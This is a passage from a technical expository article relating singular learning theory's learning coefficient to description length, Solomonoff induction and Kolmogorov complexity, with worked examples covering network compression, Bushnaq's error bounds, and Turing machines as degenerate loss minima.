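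A message of this length is possible even when the region has a shape that a box fits badly. Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Minimal Random Code Learning*, compress networks with a method that doesn't need a box. The sender and receiver use the same random number generator to produce the same list of random weight settings. The sender looks for a setting in the region and transmits its position in the list. If the region fills one part in $2^{20}$ of the space, a suitable setting usually turns up within the first few million, and its position takes about 20 bits. The search time grows exponentially with the length of the message. A 200-bit description would need about $10^{60}$ random settings, and Havasi and colleagues accept that the basic algorithm is infeasible for practical networks.

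Another problem with plain volume is that it can be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found that some pixels were never used in the test images for a small digit-recognition network, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value. They therefore replace volume with the probability that the network's random starting weights would land in the region, which is always finite. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, with a tolerance of 0.01 nats of KL divergence.

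That comes to about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 per weight, which is more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. The method tends to underestimate volumes and so overestimate bits, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close the estimates are to the truth. A prior that fits the trained weights poorly could also make the description longer than the file that stores them.

### A two-part code for singular models

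In October 2025, Urdshals and colleagues proved that a two-part code can take advantage of degeneracy. Their theorem needs the conditions of Watanabe's free energy formula, such as independent examples and an analytic log loss, and three more:

1. Each example has finitely many possible values.
2. The true distribution $q$ is in the model.
3. Every distribution in the model gives every possible value at least some fixed positive probability.

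The sender and receiver first choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and agree on a finite grid of distributions such that every distribution in the model is within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from some grid point. Because the grid contains distributions rather than weights, two weight settings that give the same distribution do not need separate entries.

Next, they need a codeword for each grid point $p^*$. Let $W$ be the set of all allowed weights, and let $V_{p^*}(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of those whose distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of $p^*$. The codeword has length

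$$\log\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(W)}{V_{p^*}(\varepsilon)},$$

so a distribution that many weights can produce gets a short codeword. These lengths correspond to probabilities that may add up to more than one, because the regions around neighbouring grid points overlap. Urdshals and colleagues rely on a careful choice of grid to keep the overlap small. If no setting of the weights lies in more than $k$ regions, dividing every probability by $k$ solves the problem and adds only $\log k$ to the message.

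To send a dataset, the sender finds the distribution in the model that fits it best, transmits the codeword of the nearest grid point $p^*$, and then transmits the data in a code based on $p^*$. The redundancy is

$$R_n = \log\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(W)}{V_{p^*}(\varepsilon)} + \sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{q(x_i)}{p^*(x_i)}.$$

The right tolerance is $\varepsilon = a/n$ for some constant $a$. Because the data are random, even the best-fitting distribution differs from the truth by a KL divergence of about $1/n$, so a much finer grid describes noise. With a much coarser grid, the second term grows faster than the first one shrinks. Suppose $\lambda = 10$ and $n = 10^6$, and count the misfit as $n\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 10/n$, the two terms add up to about 125 nats. Making the grid 100 times finer raises the total to 161, and making it 100 times coarser raises it to 1,069.

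With $\varepsilon = a/n$, the second term stays bounded as $n$ grows, and only the volume remains to be worked out. The volume law describes the region around the true distribution $q$, whereas the code uses the region around $p^*$, which depends on the data. Urdshals and colleagues show that each region fits inside the other if one multiplies the tolerance by a constant. Multiplying $\varepsilon$ by a constant $C$ changes the logarithm of the volume by about $\lambda\log C$, which does not depend on $n$. Substituting $a/n$ into the volume law then gives

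$$R_n = \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1).$$

These are the same leading terms as in Watanabe's free energy formula, so to this order the description length is the same whether the sender commits to one distribution before sending the data or averages over all the weights.

A regular model with 100 weights has $\lambda = 50$, so with a million examples the leading term is $50\log_2 10^6$, about 997 bits. If the model is instead singular with $\lambda = 10$, the leading term is 199 bits, and a multiplicity of 2 would lower the total by another 4 bits. Doubling the data adds 50 bits to the leading term for the regular model and 10 bits for the singular one.

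These figures leave out the bounded term, which the proof allows to be very large. The constant $C$ grows as the smallest probability in the third assumption shrinks. For language models, Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating a whole context window of text as one example. With 2,048 tokens (fragments of text) per example and a vocabulary of 50,000, some text must have a probability of at most $50{,}000^{-2048}$, which makes $\log C$ larger than 22,000. Even for a billion examples, the logarithm of the sample size is only 21. Since $\lambda$ multiplies both numbers, the bound on the "constant" term could be a thousand times the leading term. The theorem does not show that the term's actual value is modest, although it may well be.

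### Rounding each weight

Engineers who compress a network usually do something much cruder, called quantisation: they round every weight separately to a grid with some spacing $h$. Urdshals and colleagues give an informal argument for how many bits this takes. Rounding is safe if the whole grid cell around the trained weights $w^*$ lies in the region with excess loss below $\varepsilon$. The cell's volume is proportional to $h^d$, and the region's volume is roughly $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now the LLC at $w^*$. Setting the two equal gives $h = \varepsilon^{\lambda/d}$. A weight with a range of about 1 has $1/h$ possible rounded values, so the number of bits per weight is

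$$b \approx \log_2\frac1h = \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon.$$

For the model with 100 weights and a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, this gives 10 bits per weight in the regular case and 2 in the singular case.

The step that sets the volumes equal is not rigorous, because a cube can have the same volume as a valley without fitting inside it. Suppose there are two weights, each between $-1$ and 1, and the excess loss is $w_1^2$. At a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the acceptable weights form a strip of length 2 and width 0.02. A square with the same area has sides of 0.2, ten times the width of the strip. The formula gives 3.3 bits per weight, but rounding both weights with the same grid spacing while staying within the tolerance takes 6.6 bits each.

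In this example, if the sender uses 6.6 bits for $w_1$ and none for $w_2$, the message has exactly the length that the volume formula predicts. But a valley can also run diagonally, as it does when the loss depends only on $w_1 + w_2$. Both weights then need high precision unless the sender adjusts $w_2$ to compensate for the rounding error in $w_1$, which ordinary rounding does not do.

A cube that fits inside a region cannot have more volume than the region, so the formula gives, up to constants, the fewest bits per weight that could guarantee safe rounding. Real networks may need many more. The quantisation experiments by Urdshals and colleagues on Pythia models therefore test the heuristic, and the theorem alone would not have predicted their results.

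### What the number depends on

The size in bits depends on the prior. If we double the range of values allowed for each of 100 weights, the same region fills a smaller fraction of the space, so its description grows by 100 bits. This leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, but $\lambda$ is only the rate at which the description grows as the tolerance shrinks.

That rate can leave out nearly all of the description length. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* points out that a network could in principle store an entire body of text in the digits of a single weight. If the text has a million bits, that weight needs about a million bits of precision, and the volume at any reasonable tolerance reflects this. But if the loss is an ordinary, extremely narrow quadratic valley, $\lambda$ is $1/2$, as for any other single regular weight. The million bits are in the constant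 of the volume law. This is a good reason to measure the volume itself, as Scherlis and Belrose do, and not just its exponent.

The size also depends on the data distribution, since $\lambda$ changes with the inputs, and on the architecture, which we assume the receiver already has. For example, the random table in the earlier one-weight network is part of the architecture, so it adds nothing to the description length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* says that MDL is hard to apply to transformers because there is no principled, universal measure of model complexity. Volume in weight space is not universal, since it is defined relative to one architecture.

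The code of Urdshals and colleagues also does not identify the program that a network runs. Each codeword stands for a distribution, and the volume that determines its length includes every setting of the weights that produces nearly the same distribution, by whatever mechanism. Suppose an architecture can add modulo 113 either with a complete table, whose weights fill a fraction $2^{-87{,}000}$ of the space, or with trigonometry, whose weights fill $2^{-5{,}000}$. If the outputs are the same, a network that uses the table gets the same codeword as one that uses trigonometry, and that codeword is about 5,000 bits long.

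Counting only the volume near the trained weights would give the two networks different sizes but, like the LLC, would not identify their mechanisms.

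## How the learning coefficient relates to the length of the shortest program

Volume in weight space measures a network's complexity relative to one architecture, while Kolmogorov complexity allows any program. Kolmogorov complexity is still related to volume, because short programs take up more of the space of programs than long ones.

### Idle bits

Suppose a universal machine reads its program from a tape of $T$ bits, one bit at a time and without going back. As with the 100-bit files discussed earlier, a program of $K$ bits runs on a fraction $2^{-K}$ of all possible tapes, because the bits after it have no effect. The fraction of tapes that give the same output may be larger, because other programs can also produce that output.

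A random tape is therefore more likely to run a given short program than a given long one, although all tapes are equally likely. Solomonoff's distribution also gives a program of length $\ell$ the explicit weight $2^{-\ell}$, and the post *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* considers whether this counts simplicity twice. For example, a 1,000-bit program can be padded to 2,000 bits with code that never runs. If marking off the dead code takes 20 bits, there are about $2^{980}$ padded versions. Each has weight $2^{-2000}$, so together they add only about $2^{-1020}$ to the original program's $2^{-1000}$, an increase of about a millionth.

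The padding matters a great deal if all programs up to some enormous length are equally likely. A 2,000-bit program can have dead code too, as a commenter objected, but it has 1,000 fewer bits for padding than a 1,000-bit program, so it has fewer padded versions by a factor of $2^{1000}$. Solomonoff's weights give the same ratio.

In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq extends this picture to neural networks, where simple functions leave more of the weights free and so fill more of weight space. A program's length and its share of the tapes stay the same however closely we check its output, but the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as we tighten the tolerance. $\lambda$ therefore corresponds to the growth rate of a length rather than to a length itself.

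### An error bound for programs with limited resources

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, September 2025) turns the analogy into a pair of error bounds. AIT is algorithmic information theory, the study of shortest programs. The simpler bound concerns programs. A learner sees a series of inputs $x_i$ and predicts a label $y_i$ of 0 or 1 for each. An unknown program $\mu$ sets the probability of each label given its input. Every program of $T$ bits outputs a probability for the label, and the learner starts with equal belief in all of these programs and updates by Bayes' rule.

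The probability that the learner gives to $n$ labels in a row is the average of the probabilities that the programs give them. Let $C(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. Because of the idle bits, at least a share $2^{-C(\mu)}$ of the programs make exactly the same predictions as $\mu$. Leaving out all the others can only lower the average, so

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n) \;\ge\; 2^{-C(\mu)}\prod_{i=1}^n P_\mu(y_i \mid x_i).$$

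Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total log loss exceeds that of $\mu$ by at most $C(\mu)$ bits. If $C(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits, the learner loses at most 1,000 extra bits in total, no matter how many labels there are.

Nobody can run this learner, because some programs never halt. Bushnaq therefore limits the programs to a fixed amount of memory and number of steps. The true process $\mu$ may exceed these limits, so the bound is now relative to any program $\mu^*$ within them. The learner loses at most $C(\mu^*)$ bits more than $\mu^*$. For example, if a 5,000-bit program within the limits loses 0.01 bits more per label than $\mu$, then over a million labels the learner loses at most $5{,}000 + 10{,}000 = 15{,}000$ bits more than $\mu$. Switching to another universal machine adds the length of a translator to the bound, and the new machine needs somewhat more memory and time.

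### The same bound for networks

For a network, Bushnaq replaces the set of programs with a cube $W$ of possible weights, all equally likely in advance. Choose any weights $w^*$ in the cube and any tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $W_\varepsilon$ be the set of weights $w$ that satisfy

$$\big|\log_2 f(y \mid x, w) - \log_2 f(y \mid x, w^*)\big| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every input } x \text{ and label } y,$$

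where $f(y \mid x, w)$ is the probability that the network gives to the label. The cost of $w^*$ is

$$C(w^*, \varepsilon) = \log_2\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(W)}{\mathrm{Vol}(W_\varepsilon)}.$$

The proof repeats the earlier one. Weights outside $W_\varepsilon$ can only add to the learner's average, so we may leave them out. Weights inside it give each label at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$ times the probability that $w^*$ gives it. The learner's total log loss on $n$ labels is therefore at most

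$$C(w^*, \varepsilon) + n\varepsilon$$

bits more than that of $w^*$.

This argument doesn't require the number of examples to go to infinity, so it holds for any number of them. It also holds wherever the inputs come from, because weights in $W_\varepsilon$ agree with $w^*$ on every input. Watanabe's formula needs independent examples from one distribution, so it does not cover a classifier that trains on pictures of animals outdoors and then has to recognise animals indoors. Bushnaq's bound does cover it, provided that some setting $w^*$ works well on both. However, the bound limits only the total loss. If the bound is 300,000 bits, most of the loss could still fall on the first indoor pictures.

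A weaker condition, such as closeness on average over the training data, would not be enough. Some weights match $w^*$ on outdoor pictures but make different predictions on indoor ones. Training on outdoor pictures can't rule these weights out, so the learner still assigns them probability when the indoor pictures arrive. Counting them as equivalent to $w^*$ would make the cost too low. Weights that are close on every input are also close on average, so Bushnaq's cost is at least as high as the one based on average loss. *From SLT to AIT* originally stated this comparison backwards, and a later version corrects it. Someone who knows that certain inputs will never occur, such as pictures above a certain brightness, can drop them from the condition, which may lower the cost.

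The all-inputs condition makes the bound loose even when nothing changes between training and use. Consider 10,000 flips of a fair coin and a learner whose only parameter is the chance of heads, with a uniform prior. The best tolerance is about 0.00014. The region then fills 1/10,000 of the parameter space, and the bound is $13.3 + 1.4 = 14.7$ bits, while the learner's excess loss is 5.6 bits on average. Doubling the number of flips would add one bit to the bound but only half a bit to the actual loss, because log-probabilities change in proportion to the movement of the parameter, whereas the average loss changes with its square. A tolerance of $\varepsilon$ on every input therefore leaves a region about $\varepsilon$ wide, whereas the same tolerance on the average loss would leave one about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ wide.

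So even if $C(w^*,\varepsilon)$ grows as $\lambda'\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, the coefficient $\lambda'$ need not equal the learning coefficient. Bushnaq leaves open whether $C(w^*,\varepsilon)$ grows this way for real networks, and whether the methods that estimate the LLC could also estimate $C(w^*,\varepsilon)$.

### Can networks and programs imitate each other?

The two bounds have the same form, but this does not show that networks and programs find the same things simple. Bushnaq states two conjectures that would link them. According to one, a learner that averages over programs can do nearly as well as any network. Its excess loss relative to weights $w^*$ would be at most

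$$C(w^*,\varepsilon) + C(f) + n(\varepsilon + \tilde\varepsilon),$$

where $C(f)$ is the length of a program that runs the architecture and $\tilde\varepsilon$ is the error from rounding. Bushnaq thinks that something like this is true, since a universal machine with enough memory and time can simulate any network to a chosen precision.

The other conjecture goes in the opposite direction: a learner that averages over a network's weights can do nearly as well as any program $\mu^*$ within the resource limits. Its excess loss would be at most

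$$C(\mu^*) + C(U,\varepsilon) + n\varepsilon,$$

where $C(U,\varepsilon)$ is the cost of building the universal machine inside the network. If both conjectures held, replacing programs with networks would be almost like changing programming languages.

Bushnaq expects the conjecture about networks imitating programs to fail in general. The derivation of the network bound works for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, but polynomials of a fixed degree cannot run programs. Recurrent networks, and transformers that feed their own output back in as input, can simulate a universal machine with limited memory. For networks without such loops, Bushnaq's earlier post *Proof idea* suggests that the natural comparison is with circuit size rather than program length.

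Even for networks that can run programs, Bushnaq has not found a proof. In a comment on *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq describes an attempt that stores each bit of a program in one ReLU neuron. If the program is short, the spare neurons can have large negative offsets so that they never fire, and their other weights hardly matter. However, a spare neuron's offset has to stay low, and its incoming weights must not grow large enough to overcome it. If this ruled out half of the possible settings of each spare neuron, a million spare neurons would add a million bits to the description of a 1,000-bit program. Unused bits on a tape add nothing, because the machine never reads them. Bushnaq's constructions so far multiply the program's length by some factor greater than one, and it is unclear whether a better design would avoid this.

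### A constant or a logarithm

*Proof idea*, which was online by February 2025, made the stronger claim that Bayesian learning on a transformer is a form of Solomonoff induction with limited resources. Daniel Murfet doubted that this would connect $\lambda$ to Kolmogorov complexity. In a comment on *Proof idea*, he pointed out that with countably many hypotheses and any prior, a Bayesian learner's total excess loss is at most $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. The bound involves Kolmogorov complexity only if one chooses a prior that gives a hypothesis of complexity $K$ the probability $2^{-K}$.

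Bushnaq replied that nobody has to choose such a prior. If the network can run programs, unused weights already favor short ones, as unused bits do on a tape. This answer depends on the construction Bushnaq still lacks, at least if the learning coefficient is to match the program's length exactly.

Murfet's other objection is harder to answer. With continuous weights, the prior affects only a constant term in the loss, while the term that grows with $n$ is $\lambda\log n$, where $\lambda$ depends on the true distribution. Murfet saw no clear reason to focus on the constant when a larger term also reflects the complexity of the truth. On this view, Kolmogorov complexity is central to Solomonoff's theory only because the theory's hypotheses are countable.

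Real computers store only finitely many values per weight, which makes the list countable. Murfet argues that this makes no difference until there are enough data to distinguish neighbouring values. Similarly, engineers describe sound in a solid with differential equations, although the solid consists of atoms. If the posterior determines a regular weight to within about $1/\sqrt n$ and the stored values are $2^{-16}$ apart, the spacing starts to matter at about four billion examples. In a direction where the loss is $w^4$, the precision is only about $n^{-1/4}$, so it takes around $10^{19}$ examples.

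Murfet expected a one-sided relation. For Turing machines whose code can vary continuously, the length of a program puts an upper limit on its LLC, because unused code makes the loss degenerate. Bushnaq accepted that calling $\lambda$ a sort of Kolmogorov complexity had been misleading.

### A learning coefficient inside Solomonoff's sum

In September 2026, Troiani and Murfet proved an inequality that connects the two theories without requiring a network to run programs. They start from Solomonoff's sum and ask which of its terms correspond to Bayesian learning with a given statistical model. The sum is over programs, while the Bayesian evidence $Z_n$ is an integral over weights. But a program can approximate this integral by dividing the weight space into small cells and adding up their contributions.

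Their program writes an endless series of made-up observations. It takes random bits as input and works as follows.

1. The current cell is at first the whole parameter space.
2. Before writing observation number $t$, the program halves the cell along every axis and picks one of the pieces at random, according to the prior. It repeats this until the log-probability of any observation varies by at most $1/t^2$ between the centre and the rest of the cell.
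3. It draws an observation from the model at the centre of the cell, writes it down, and moves on to the next.

Troiani and Murfet give an example with two parameters between 0 and 1 and a uniform prior. Each observation is a bit that equals 1 with probability $(4+w_1+w_2)/16$. The program draws the first bit from the model at the centre of the parameter square, where this probability is $5/16$. It then picks one of the four quadrants and draws the second bit from the model at that quadrant's centre. Before the third bit it subdivides twice more, leaving a cell with sides of $1/8$, which it also uses for the fourth bit. By the thousandth bit, the sides are $2^{-19}$.

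The cells have to keep shrinking because the same program must work for every $n$. With a fixed grid, each observation would add some error to the log-probability, and the total would grow without limit. Here the total error after $n$ observations is at most

$$1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac1{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64.$$

The probability $P(z)$ that the program's output starts with a given string $z$ of $n$ observations therefore satisfies

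$$e^{-\pi^2/6}\,Z_n \;\le\; P(z) \;\le\; e^{\pi^2/6}\,Z_n.$$

The factor $e^{\pi^2/6}$ is about 5.2, so the program reproduces the evidence to within 2.4 bits, however many observations there are.

A universal machine with random input runs this program with probability at least $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length. Solomonoff's distribution $M$ therefore satisfies $M(z) \ge 2^{-\ell}e^{-\pi^2/6}Z_n$, or

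$$-\log M(z) \;\le\; -\log Z_n + \ell\log 2 + \frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

This holds for every string, with no assumption about where the data come from. It does require that the model's probabilities be computable, stay above some positive minimum and not change too abruptly with the weights. If the data $X^n$, a string of $n$ observations, also meet the conditions of Watanabe's free energy formula, that formula limits how far $-\log M$ can exceed the total log loss of the best weights:

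$$-\log M(X^n) - nL_n(w_0) \;\le\; \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1).$$ A similar argument was already familiar for regular models, with $d/2$ in place of $\lambda$, but Troiani and Murfet supply the program that it needs and extend it to singular ones. They took the idea from the two-part code of Urdshals and colleagues.

The length $\ell$ covers the sampling procedure and a description of the model, but not any particular weights. The one-weight network from earlier has 10,000 random numbers built into its architecture and a learning coefficient of only $1/4$, so its $\lambda\log n$ term is small. But any program that describes the model has to contain the random numbers, so $\ell$ is large. Adding $\ell$ to the total prevents a designer from hiding complexity in the architecture.

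### How far the bound reaches

The theorem gives an upper bound on $-\log M$ but no lower bound, so a low $\lambda$ guarantees that the data have a short description, after adding the bits needed to specify the model, but a high $\lambda$ does not rule one out. For example, a short program can generate a long table of pseudorandom numbers, but a network without loops may have to store most of the table in its weights.

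If some program computes the true distribution, the bound also cannot be the best one for large $n$. A universal machine runs a program of $K$ bits with probability $2^{-K}$, so the overhead is at most about $K$ bits for every $n$, whereas $\lambda\log n$ eventually exceeds any constant. This is Murfet's contrast between constants and logarithms again, but here the constant gives the better bound.

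However, it can take an enormous number of examples before a fixed-length description becomes the shorter one. Suppose that the true distribution is a network with a million weights of 16 bits each. Listing the weights takes $1.6\times10^7$ bits. If $\lambda = 10^4$ and there are $10^9$ examples, $\lambda\log_2 n$ is only about $3\times10^5$ bits, less than a fiftieth of that. The list becomes shorter only when $\log_2 n$ reaches 1,600, at about $10^{482}$ examples. These figures leave out the description of the architecture, which both methods need, and a constant in the bound that could be large. But if a 1,000-bit program could generate the same weights, it would be shorter than both from the start. The learning coefficient is therefore most informative when the network has a lot of degeneracy and no very short program produces its weights.

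Comparisons at a fixed $n$ also depend on the universal machine. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that one can choose the machine so that Solomonoff's distribution takes any form on strings up to a given length. They add that the constants in its guarantees become large when it is compared with a specialised method that uses background knowledge. They therefore let programs consult all the information that a learner already has, which makes the dependence on the machine explicit but does not remove it. For someone who knows Hamlet, for example, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to specify the play. Similarly, $\ell$ would be small on a machine with a library of standard architectures.

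### Trees of cells

Troiani and Murfet's nested cells form a tree, in which each cell branches into the pieces inside it. Troiani and Murfet compare this tree with one that Max Hennick and Matthias Dellago built in a March 2026 preprint, *Learning coefficients, fractals, and trees in parameter space*. As Troiani and Murfet describe it, Hennick and Dellago choose a threshold $t$ and remove every cell that contains no weights with excess loss below $t$. The prior probability of the remaining branches is the volume of near-optimal weights, so it shrinks as $t^\lambda$, up to logarithmic factors.

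If a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1 has an excess loss of $w^2$ and the threshold is $2^{-12}$, the surviving weights are those below $2^{-6}$. In the tree, these are the branches that go left six times and then either way at every later step, so the weight's first six binary digits must be 0 and the rest can be either 0 or 1. If the excess loss is $w^4$, only the first three digits must be 0. Dividing six and three by 12 gives the two learning coefficients, $1/2$ and $1/4$.

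This is the idle-bits argument in weight space. The fixed digits are like the bits of a program and the later digits are like the rest of the tape, except that lowering the threshold makes the "program" longer. The mass dimension in fractal geometry is a similar exponent, which measures how quickly the amount of material in a ball grows with the ball's radius. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) interprets the LLC as effectively such a dimension, with the loss level in place of the radius.

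### Small weights and short programs

Other researchers have connected program length to networks without using volume. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that apply the same layer over and over, with a context that grows by one position at each step. Such a network can simulate any Turing machine. Its weights are whole multiples of a fixed number $\delta$, up to some maximum size. Let $\|\theta\|_p^p$ be the sum of the $p$-th powers of the weights' sizes, which for $p=2$ is the quantity that weight decay penalises. Musat proves that the smallest value of this sum for a network that computes a function $f$ satisfies

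$$\frac{\min\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program for $f$ and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows.

Each nonzero weight adds at least $\delta^p$ to the sum, so the left side is at least the number of nonzero weights. We can turn a network into a program by listing the positions and values of its nonzero weights. With $N$ nonzero weights, each position takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so the program has about $N\log_2 N$ bits, and $N$ cannot be much less than $K/\log_2 K$. To turn a program into a network, Musat stores the program's bits in the pattern of zeros and nonzeros of a large matrix. The rest of the network reads the pattern and runs the program. For a program of a million bits, $K/\log_2 K$ is about 50,000 nonzero weights, each storing about 20 bits in its position.

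The formula is accurate only for extremely long programs. For a million-bit program, the matrix in Musat's proof has about 375,000 nonzero entries, more than seven times the number the formula gives. Even for a program of $10^{12}$ bits, it has about twice as many as the formula gives.

Musat's theorem also concerns the single best network, not the volume around it. It shows that a network with small weights can compute a simple function, but not that such networks fill much of weight space, which is what a Bayesian learner would need. Musat also considers weights drawn independently at random as the network's width grows without limit. If the expected number of nonzero weights stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output. If it becomes infinite, the chance of a small total norm goes to zero. Musat leaves open whether networks in the infinite case still compute simple functions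 because many of their nonzero weights are idle. This question is close to Bushnaq's unproved conjecture that networks can imitate programs.

### A code for transformers that matches program length

If ordinary priors over weights do not favour short programs strongly enough, one can design a prior that does. Peter Shaw and colleagues did this in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (ICLR 2026). They use a compiler to write a simulator of a universal machine into a transformer's weights. They store the program in adjustable vectors that precede the input and serve as the machine's tape. The simulator takes a constant number of bits to describe, so the description of the whole network is as long as the program plus a constant. As the transformer gets more layers and a longer tape, the shortest total message for any dataset approaches, up to a constant, the shortest that any two-part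 code could achieve.

They also prove this for a prior that works with ordinary gradient-based training, a mixture of bell curves shared between groups of weights. In this version, the sender transmits a probability distribution for each weight instead of an exact value, and the message length depends only on how much that distribution differs from the prior. The vectors on the unused part of the tape have no effect, so the sender leaves their distributions equal to the prior, and these idle bits now add nothing to the message length. Bushnaq needed idle bits to add no length under a uniform prior, but could not get that result.

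The bound depends heavily on the details of the code. Shaw and colleagues calculate that a code with rounded weights, an adjustable tape length and the same weights in every layer needs at most the program's length plus the logarithm of the tape's length, plus a constant. For a 1,000-bit program on a tape with a million squares, that is about 1,020 bits before adding the constant. Without these three features, their bound grows in proportion to the length of the tape and the number of layers, whatever program the network runs. Storing the program in the layers instead of on the tape makes the bound grow with the square of the program's length. Musat's construction suggests that a code that lists only the nonzero weights might avoid this quadratic growth.

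Shaw and colleagues then tested whether training finds the short solutions that their theory allows. The task was parity, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. They built one solution by hand with the compiler and trained other transformers from random starting weights. In the table, accuracy on new data means accuracy on strings outside the range of the training data.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Description of the weights (bits) | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
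|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary log loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective correctly ranks the hand-built network first, since it has by far the shortest description and is the only one that generalises. But training from random weights produced a network whose description was more than 3,000 times as long. Shaw and colleagues found one probable cause of a similar failure in a smaller network with a simpler task. The hand-built solution used a prior with several narrow peaks, so that many weights could share a few values and be described in few bits, but training merged the peaks into one.

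## Turing machines as degenerate minima of a loss function

Musat and Shaw and colleagues start with a neural network and build a program into it. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani instead start with ordinary Turing machines, make the codes of these machines continuous, and study a loss function near each code. Since they already understand each program, they can check whether the geometry of the loss reflects how the program works.

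### Earlier work on program synthesis

Program synthesis is the task of finding a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. In *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge treated this as Bayesian learning over continuous codes. Their motivation was partly physical. A computer might store a bit as the magnetisation of a piece of metal, which constantly fluctuates around one of two stable values. The bit is therefore a range of physical states, and they suggested that we might also understand a program better by considering it together with its surroundings.

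They also gave a formula for the limit that a program's length puts on its learning coefficient. Suppose the codes have room for $M$ states and $N$ symbols, with one rule for each combination. When a rule can vary continuously, it has $M+N$ free numbers. A program that needs only $M'$ states and $N'$ symbols uses $M'N'$ rules, and the other rules can be anything. It follows that

$$\lambda \le \tfrac12 (M+N)\,M'N'.$$

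For example, a code with six states and four symbols has 240 free parameters, and a regular model of that size would have $\lambda = 120$. If two states and three symbols are enough for the task, $\lambda$ is at most 30. The bound depends only on how many states and symbols there are, but $\lambda$ also depends on how the program uses them.

In detectA, one of Clift and colleagues' test problems, the machine must accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The codes have 30 free numbers, so a regular model would have $\lambda = 15$. Clift and colleagues sampled from the posterior and estimated $\lambda$ at between 3.2 and 8.1, depending on the settings, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 3.5. They meant these estimates only as rough checks. One exact solution has 14 directions in which the code can vary freely, which implies that $\lambda$ is at most $(30-14)/2 = 8$.

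Waring (2021), in *Geometric Perspectives on Program Synthesis and Semantics*, extended the framework to a wider class of tasks, such as those that specify the contents of any square of the tape. Waring aimed to use the geometry around different algorithms for the same function to tell them apart.

### Noisy codes

Murfet and Troiani use a universal machine with four tapes. The description tape holds the code of the simulated machine. The work tape holds that machine's data, the state tape holds its current state, and a small staging tape serves as scratch space.

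The code is a list of rules, each with five entries: the symbol under the head, the current state, the symbol to write, the next state, and the move (left, right or stay). To simulate one step, the universal machine scans the whole list from left to right and compares the first two entries of each rule with the current symbol and state. If both match, it copies the other three entries to the staging tape. When it reaches the end of the list, it carries out the instructions on the staging tape.

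In a noisy code, the first two entries of each rule stay fixed and each of the last three is a probability distribution. For example, "go to the state accept" might become "accept with probability 0.99, reject with probability 0.01". Ordinary codes are the corners of the space of noisy codes, where every distribution puts all its probability on one value. detectA has three symbols (blank, A and B) and two states (reject and accept), so it has six rules. Each rule has two free numbers for the symbol, one for the state and two for the move, for a total of 30.

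To run a noisy code, Murfet and Troiani draw a new value every time the universal machine uses an entry, independently of all other draws, rather than drawing a single ordinary code at random and using it for the whole run. The machine even recalculates values it calculated earlier, with new draws, each time it uses them. For example, if the current state came from a noisy entry, the machine recalculates it for each rule that it compares the state with, so it may find "accept" in one comparison and "reject" in the next.

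No real computer behaves quite like this, but independent draws carry more information because they make the failure rate depend on how the program uses each entry. If the machine used one draw for the whole run, the output would just be an average over ordinary codes. As Waring explains, the continuous space would then offer nothing beyond what we could learn by running every code separately, though that would take far longer. Suppose a program uses an entry twice and fails only if it gets the wrong value both times. With an error rate of 1%, a single draw for the whole run gives a 1% chance of failure, the same as for a program that fails whenever the entry is wrong. With independent draws, the chance is 0.01%.

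### A loss with programs among its minima

To define a loss, we fix a set of inputs with probabilities $q(x)$, a number of steps $t$, and the correct final state for each input. Let $e(x,w)$ be the probability that the noisy code $w$ ends in a wrong state on input $x$. Murfet and Troiani study the function

$$H(w) = \sum_x q(x)\,e(x,w)^2.$$

$H$ is a polynomial in the entries of the code. It is zero if the code never makes a mistake and positive otherwise, so every ordinary program that solves the task is a minimum of $H$.

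There are usually other minima. If the program never uses some rule, that rule's entries can have any distribution without causing mistakes. Waring proves that if a noisy code solves such a task exactly, so does every ordinary code it could produce. The exact solutions therefore include edges and faces that connect one program to another.

Singular learning theory uses the KL divergence rather than $H$, but near an exact solution the divergence lies between two constant multiples of $H$. The two functions therefore have the same learning coefficient and the same directions of zero curvature. To get these bounds, Murfet and Troiani have to add a small chance $\mu$ that a coin flip replaces the answer, both in the true distribution and in the model. Without the coin flip, the divergence on an input would be $-\log(1-e)$, which is roughly $e$ rather than $e^2$, and the divergence would not have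 zero slope at programs.

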